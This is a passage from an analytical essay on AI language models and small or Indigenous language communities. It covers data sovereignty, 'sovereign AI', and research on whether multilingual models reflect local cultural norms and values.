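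In *The Ethical Question* (2024), Linda Wiechetek and other researchers who build Sámi language tools object to the usual methods. They argue that text on the web doesn't reliably follow the current written standard, that people who train models on Indigenous languages often can't read the training data or the output, and that developers ignore the rights attached to corpora. Machine-generated pages make all of these problems worse. The first problem matters for North Sámi because its present common spelling dates only from 1979, so a project that digitised every old book could teach a model forms that schools no longer accept. Even with excellent legal access to such texts, a library can still need Sámi editors to decide which ones belong in a corpus.

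Latam-GPT, a free model led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, covers a whole region. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Mapuche, Rapanui, Guaraní, Nahuatl and Quechua among its training languages. The magazine campaigns for Indigenous causes and admires the project. Its list doesn't show how much text each language contributed or who agreed to its use. A supporter it quotes wants Indigenous peoples to take part "in the model's validation". That would let them check the model after others had chosen the data, but it wouldn't give them the right to decide whether their language is included. Most Nahuatl speakers live in Mexico, so they can't vote out a Chilean government that handles their language badly.

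In India, official status matters even to a large minority. Gondi has nearly three million speakers but is not in the constitution's schedule of recognised languages, and a research scholar quoted by IC Magazine blames this for some of the language's difficulties. In September 2025 a group of Indian universities launched Adi Vaani, a set of tools for tribal languages that includes translation between Gondi, Hindi and English. The tools help people who need to talk to a doctor or an official, but they came decades after equivalent work on Hindi, and from engineers in the big cities rather than from an agreement with Gondi institutions.

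Rich countries with strong Indigenous movements also have gaps in their AI policies. Margaret Yun-Pu Tu, a legal scholar from Taiwan's Amis people, writes in Policy Options that Canadian health researchers often cite the OCAP principles but that national AI policy has made little use of them. Taiwan recognises 16 Indigenous groups, but she finds that its AI policies largely omit their rights.

### "Sovereign AI" and extraction at home

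Governments increasingly describe their national models and data centres as "sovereign AI". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies such as NVIDIA now sell sovereignty as a product, and compares this to oil concessions in the twentieth-century Middle East. Foreign companies won exclusive rights over land, so the host country had the oil but much less control over the industry. A government that buys a "sovereign" model from abroad could similarly end up with a system that carries a national label but that it can't run or repair alone.

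An obvious weakness in the comparison, which Yew and colleagues concede, is that oil companies came to buy a resource, whereas AI companies say they are selling one. They reply that a supplier can also be taking a resource if it learns from the country's data. They recommend tracing that data and measuring how much technical ability the country gains. Those are sensible tests for Iceland and Nunavut too. Iceland does fairly well on the second, because Miðeind employs people who can build and test language tools whether or not OpenAI works with them.

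For minorities, foreign suppliers may be a smaller problem than their own government. A ministry can gather a minority's stories from public archives, publish them in an open national corpus and give every developer permission to use them. It makes little difference to the storytellers' grandchildren that their own government did the collecting. The infrastructure also burdens the people who live near it. IC Magazine reports opposition in Chile to data centres that use water in drought-stricken areas, and quotes one objector as saying, "We end up being everybody's backyard." The complaint concerns Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but nationally owned data centres need cooling too.

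Defenders of national programmes can fairly reply that developers already scrape minority languages without anyone's consent, so an imperfect public project that publishes its data can still be an improvement. A Sámi or Gondi organisation would struggle to pay for pretraining, but it can adapt a national model for far less. Voters can also remove a government, whereas only shareholders can remove a company's management.

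The last reply is weak for the groups in question, because a people that makes up 2% of the electorate is usually outvoted. A state could make up for this by giving the minority's own institutions a veto over their material and a fixed share of the budget. Spano and Zhang propose building Indigenous data sovereignty into public-private partnerships from the start. For Nunavut, that would mean settling who owns the translation data before the next contract with Microsoft. The government would lose some freedom to negotiate and might get a slightly worse price, but it could offer the developer permission that the minority had actually given.

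## Whose norms end up in the model

A model's norms are the values, manners and judgements of what is proper that its answers express. They affect, for example, how it advises an Inuk teenager who has quarrelled with a grandparent. A contract that settled who owns Nunavut's translation data would not settle how the model should answer that teenager. A community might share its data hoping that models will learn its norms along with its language. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on where in training the norms come from.

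### Four stages at which norms enter

Norms first enter the model during pretraining. If most family stories in the training data end with a teenager standing up to a grandparent, the model will tend to end new family stories that way. Speakers of small languages contribute to this data, usually without being asked, but outsiders or translation software wrote much of the text in their languages.

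Then the developer fine-tunes the model on example answers and human ratings. A rater compares several answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer raters will prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model until its answers score well on the second model. If raters like brisk, confident advice, the main model learns to give it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such ratings inevitably reflect the raters' cultural backgrounds. Speakers of small languages rarely take part, and Iceland's 40 volunteers are the best-known exception. Hiring a rater in Kisumu would not by itself bring Luo norms into the model, because raters normally follow the company's instructions on what makes a good answer.

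Developers also write rules for their models. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec and trains its models to follow them. Users can't change some of these rules, but many more are defaults that users and application developers can override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone on OpenAI's staff can propose a change and that people from across the company approve the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, which has led to many changes. Dholuo speakers, like other members of the public, can therefore comment on the rules but have no part in approving them.

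OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version of the Spec organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version has models follow relevant social norms by default and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. This could leave more room for local manners, although OpenAI still decides through training which norms count as relevant. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully match it.

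Safety tests come last, and they influence norms because a developer will usually retrain a model that fails. OpenAI's published test suite checks its models against the company's own Spec, so a community norm missing from the Spec is likely to be missing from the test too. Speakers of small languages seldom write or mark these tests. A translated test covers only harms that somebody elsewhere thought of, a weakness it shares with FLEURS, which contains almost no Māori content. For example, a model could pass every question about weapons and still recite a story that only certain families may tell.

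### Does better language bring a better cultural fit?

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also better match its speakers' values. They asked three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, to imagine surveying ten random people on topics ranging from the environment to religion. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and named no country, so the language was the only clue. One of the six models, an early version of ChatGPT, also labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The team then compared the share of replies in favour on each topic with results from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which cover representative samples of adults in 92 countries.

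In the Gemma models, better language scores went with a better fit between the models' answers and people's values in all four languages. In OpenAI's models, this clearly held only for English, where the estimated effect was 0.11. The estimate was close to zero for Danish (0.009) and negative for Dutch (−0.19), meaning that better Dutch scores went with a worse fit. The Portuguese estimate of 0.089 was too uncertain to count as an effect. The highest correlation between any model's answers and people's values was only about 0.4.

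Much of the problem was noise. The models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt, and a model whose answers vary at random can't match Danish opinion closely. A model's consistency predicted its cultural fit better than its language skill did.

Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the answers matched American values better than local ones. They did for five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. This comparison is delicate because most of the countries' values correlate with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model can match the wrong country's values nearly as well as the right one's.

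Results for newer models are similar. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They asked each question in four ways. The first changed only the language. The other three also said that the user came from a given country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how far each method moved the answers towards those of real respondents, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved away from those of real respondents.

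| Model | Language only | User's country named | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the answers, but in three of the four models it moved them slightly further from what the speakers think. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction closed about a fifth of the original distance. The distance could hardly have reached zero, because the study compared a single answer with a whole population's spread of opinion. Most of the improvement was on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and the models remained poor at questions about democracy and trust in institutions.

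*Clash of Languages* (November 2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. The size and direction of the shift vary by topic. The shifts did not match differences in speakers' values on any of the 11 topics the paper compared with the World Values Survey. But with only 16 languages, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to stand out from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

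None of this research measures how well a model fits the norms of a small language community. The surveys represent countries, so they provide little information about the Sámi, who are a small minority in every country where they live. The Wedgwood study's 13 countries include Kenya, but all the Kenyan participants were interviewed in English. It is reasonable to infer that models fit Luo or Sámi norms no better than Danish ones, but nobody has shown this.

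A model's knowledge of a culture is easier to test than its values. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from native sources across 11 language groups, and found that strong multilingual scores can hide large gaps in cultural knowledge. The models often gave confident answers on unfamiliar subjects, so users got no warning that the answers might be wrong. Letting the models look up documents gave only limited and uneven help, so a community's own archive may not be enough to correct a foreign base model. *CultureScope* (2025), which tested models on Spanish and Chinese culture, found that more reasoning does not reliably make up for missing knowledge either.

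### Knowledge that flows into English

A model may have learned about a culture and still answer badly in that culture's language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested eight models on nine countries in seven languages. The models often answered questions about a culture better in English than in its main language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) similarly found that models generally matched people's moral judgements best in English, even when the people had given those judgements in Chinese or another language.

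Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, ran an experiment that helps explain this. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia, then trained it further on Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian. For each language they made two versions of the model from the same data. In one they placed some English sentences beside their translations so that the model could connect the languages, and in the other they scattered the same sentences and translations. The difference between the two versions' scores on questions about the local culture is an estimate of how much knowledge crossed from one language to the other.

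Knowledge transferred both ways between English and Korean, and between English and Chinese. With Tibetan and Mongolian, much more transferred into English than out of it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because of how often cultural facts appear in each language's text. Facts about Tibetan culture were about 60 times as common, per document, in the Tibetan text as in the English text, while the ratio for Korean culture was less than two.

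This result is awkward for a community that gives its text to a developer, because Tibetan text improves the model's answers about Tibetan culture in English, while English text does little to improve its answers in Tibetan. The experiment can't show how strong the effect is in a commercial system, because the model had only 0.5 billion parameters and Tibetan made up a far larger share of its training than it would in a general assistant. The questions also tested facts rather than norms, and a model can learn when a festival takes place without learning who should lead it.

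English may have an advantage partly because models do some of their processing in it. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined models' internal layers as they processed French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. For words that carry most of the meaning, the layers' representations came close to an English word before shifting to one in the target language. They could also steer the models' output more effectively with internal signals computed from English text. *LinguaMap* (2026) lists several other studies with similar findings.

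Not all models follow this pattern. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites Japanese models that default to their main training language, and work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found concepts that aren't tied to any particular language. More balanced training data seems to reduce the role of English.

These researchers measured how close a model's internal numbers are to English words. Such closeness is weak evidence that the model applies American values. A model's internal numbers can come close to the English word "respect" while it produces an answer in Māori, and the model can still explain correctly who speaks first at a *pōwhiri* (welcome ceremony) if its training data covered the point.

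### Training in one language changes behaviour in others

English has a more direct influence through fine-tuning. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned models on only English examples, then measured how compassionate their answers were. The subject of the examples affected scores on the 30 test items in English and on 84 items in other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a model for good answers. Most of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others, and English was often not the best language to train in. Less carried over to Swahili and Telugu, where training in the language itself made a bigger difference. These results are mildly encouraging for small language communities, though the study measured performance on tasks, not values.

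Moral reasoning seems to transfer between languages more when the languages are similar than when the cultures are. Korean and Hindi share a basic word order, and in *MET* (2026), training on Korean improved a model's score in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi did the same for Korean. Chinese and Korean share a Confucian heritage, but training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. These differences are small and come from a small model. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) found that concepts of value transferred mainly from a model's dominant languages to the others, though this pattern was weaker in a model with more balanced training data.

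Together, these results make it likely that ratings from English speakers shape a model's manners in te reo Māori, even if no Māori speaker has ever rated an answer. None of the studies tested this directly. They cover example answers, rewards for tasks, and concepts inside the model, so extending them to ratings of good manners is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

A community's own ratings might influence a model more than their number suggests if they address the specific point at issue. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Pairs about culture in general shifted the models' factual answers, but less than pairs about the facts themselves did.

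### "Who was their kumu?"

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu, in a state that requires its schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. The researchers showed the educators answers and pictures that ChatGPT and Gemini had produced in March 2025, and asked what kind of tool would help them check such output.

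One example was a maths puzzle for fifth graders in Honolulu about three children picking pineapples. Pineapple plantations played a large part in Hawaiʻi's colonisation, and one participant said that pineapples "don't represent us at all". Participants would have preferred something from their students' lives, such as taro. Another teacher used ChatGPT to organise *moʻolelo*, or traditional stories, and found that it had mixed up two about Māui.

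Better models should make fewer mistakes of that kind. But the teachers also described a norm that a model can break without making a mistake. A story or proverb often has no single correct version, because practitioners interpret it differently. People decide whether to trust a version by asking who told it and who taught that person. One teacher would ask of any author, "who was their kumu?", meaning their teacher.

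If a chatbot retold a story in faultless Hawaiian, with every detail as a respected storyteller would give it, a listener following the teachers' norm would still have no reason to trust it, because it would come from nobody in particular. Tests of language or facts would not detect this problem. An ordinary citation would not solve it either, since it identifies a document and not a line of teachers. Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, similarly says in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) that the meaning of knowledge shifts when it isn't "underwritten by someone in the community".

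Training on more Hawaiian text would not solve this, because a model doesn't keep a reliable record of where it learned each thing. Under some agreements, that information is removed in advance, as in Iceland, where novels were cut into anonymous fragments. To satisfy the norm, somebody has to keep a record of sources and their teachers, and the system has to look it up when it answers. The teachers sketched a tool that would do this, but it would need a collection of approved sources and people with the authority to approve them. Some of the teachers who would have to contribute were already afraid to put their teaching materials online in case others misused them.

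Text in Hawaiian doesn't always express Hawaiian norms, either. One teacher described reading in a Hawaiian-language newspaper that surfing was bad. Participants said that the editorial lines of such newspapers depended on who ran them, but a crawler would label all of their text Hawaiian.

The workshops are good evidence that the norm exists and that these teachers care about it, but they don't show how often chatbots break it. The researchers chose the examples, and today's models might well write a better puzzle. Half the participants said they had come across biased output themselves.

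### Text, ratings, rules and tests

Norway's Mímir project tested whether contributed text changes a model's language skills, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether it changes a model's values. The indirect evidence is discouraging. A small language supplies a tiny share of the pretraining data, later training in English affects how a model responds in every language, and models that were better at Danish didn't reliably fit Danish values better. Text does supply knowledge, though, and a model can hardly follow a rule about storytelling that is missing from its training data.

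A community that shares its archive mainly in the hope of changing a model's values may therefore be giving up too much. In the earlier invented example, Iceland valued good Icelandic in ChatGPT at 8, lost 2 by sharing its data and paid another 2, for a gain of 4. Suppose 3 of that 8 was for Icelandic norms that never appear in the model. Iceland's gain is then 1. If Iceland had known this before bargaining, the halfway price would have been 0.5 and its gain 2.5.

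An hour of rating answers probably changes a model's norms more than an hour of writing pretraining text, because ratings directly determine which of several possible answers the model learns to give. Iceland's volunteers had this kind of influence when they chose and rewrote GPT-4's answers. But they did so to improve its Icelandic, and neither Iceland nor OpenAI has reported whether the answers also became more Icelandic in outlook.

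A government can also collect ratings without a developer's invitation. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that gathers prompts and preferences in French. Developers are free to ignore such data, but a language community could still copy the idea on a small scale. A few hundred careful comparisons on matters such as who may tell a story would give the community something new to license.

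OpenAI has been willing to adapt its products for governments and large partners. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching methods. Estonian has only about a million speakers, but it is the official language of a state. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) covers reports that the company was working with the Abu Dhabi group G42 on a version suited to the Emirates' dialect, culture and laws.

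Such versions may differ in language or tone, but OpenAI said in February 2026 that localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) made an exception for legal compliance. Unlike a tribal broadcaster, which can only request changes, a parliament can use such an exception to change what a model leaves out by passing a law.

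In another of the Hawaiian examples, ChatGPT said Captain James Cook's visit "ended tragically" with his death but left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. That complaint is about the balance of facts, so the limit on localisation means a Hawaiian edition of ChatGPT could not fix it. OpenAI would have to change the answer for everyone, and the teachers have no special say in that.

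A community can write rules for its own product without negotiating. OpenAI lets developers direct the applications they build on its models, within limits it sets. A network of Hawaiian schools could build an assistant and instruct it never to tell a story without naming the teller and the teller's teacher. The instruction would work only as well as the records of those names, and it would affect only the people who used that assistant.

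A role in testing is probably the easiest to win from a developer, for the same reason that quality review is. A community could prepare a private test of norms, as Te Hiku did for speech with Te Taumata. The power this gives depends on what happens after a bad score. The right to delay a release, or to stop a company from advertising support for the language, would give the community far more power than an invitation to comment. No published agreement appears to give a small language community such a right, or a vote on a developer's rules.

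### Common rules, local disagreements and adapting on request

Some norms ought to be the same for every user. OpenAI's red lines, which include refusing to enable persecution or mass surveillance, apply wherever it deploys its models. A woman in danger from her relatives needs the same help in every language, regardless of how her neighbours answered survey questions about obedience. Making a model match average opinion more closely is therefore not always an improvement, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on when it is.

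Bargaining over norms could also go badly because the party doing the bargaining is so often a government. GPT-4 once answered, correctly, that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of the Dokdo islands. Yew and colleagues report that this answer, which conflicts with the South Korean government's position, prompted efforts to build Korean models. If facts were negotiable, any government with enough money could pay for a model that gives its own version of history. This risk is a strong reason for OpenAI's limit on localisation, but a much weaker objection to a rule about who may tell a story, because such a rule doesn't require anyone else to believe anything.

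Members of a community also disagree with each other. Some of the Oʻahu teachers saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle. The teachers also disagreed about who should run a tool for checking AI answers. Participants in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third were interested in leaving it to each school. Whoever won a role in rating answers or writing rules would have to choose between such views, which reopens the dispute over who may speak for a language. A model that always gave the majority's opinion would fit the community on average but misrepresent the members who disagree.

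Many users might prefer a model that adapts when they ask. This approach respects individual choice, needs no representative body, and works to some extent. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that telling later GPT models which country to answer for improved the fit for 71–81% of countries, although a Western default remained. In the newer results, naming a country usually has more effect than changing the language.

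But a model can adapt only to norms it has learned about, and Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which naming a country produced stereotyped reasons. The user must also know what to ask for. Some of the Oʻahu teachers said they didn't know how to get culturally relevant answers. A Native Hawaiian teacher expected many colleagues newly arrived from the mainland to use a faulty picture of a traditional bamboo stamp "without thinking twice". Those colleagues depend on the default answer because they don't know enough to ask for a different one.
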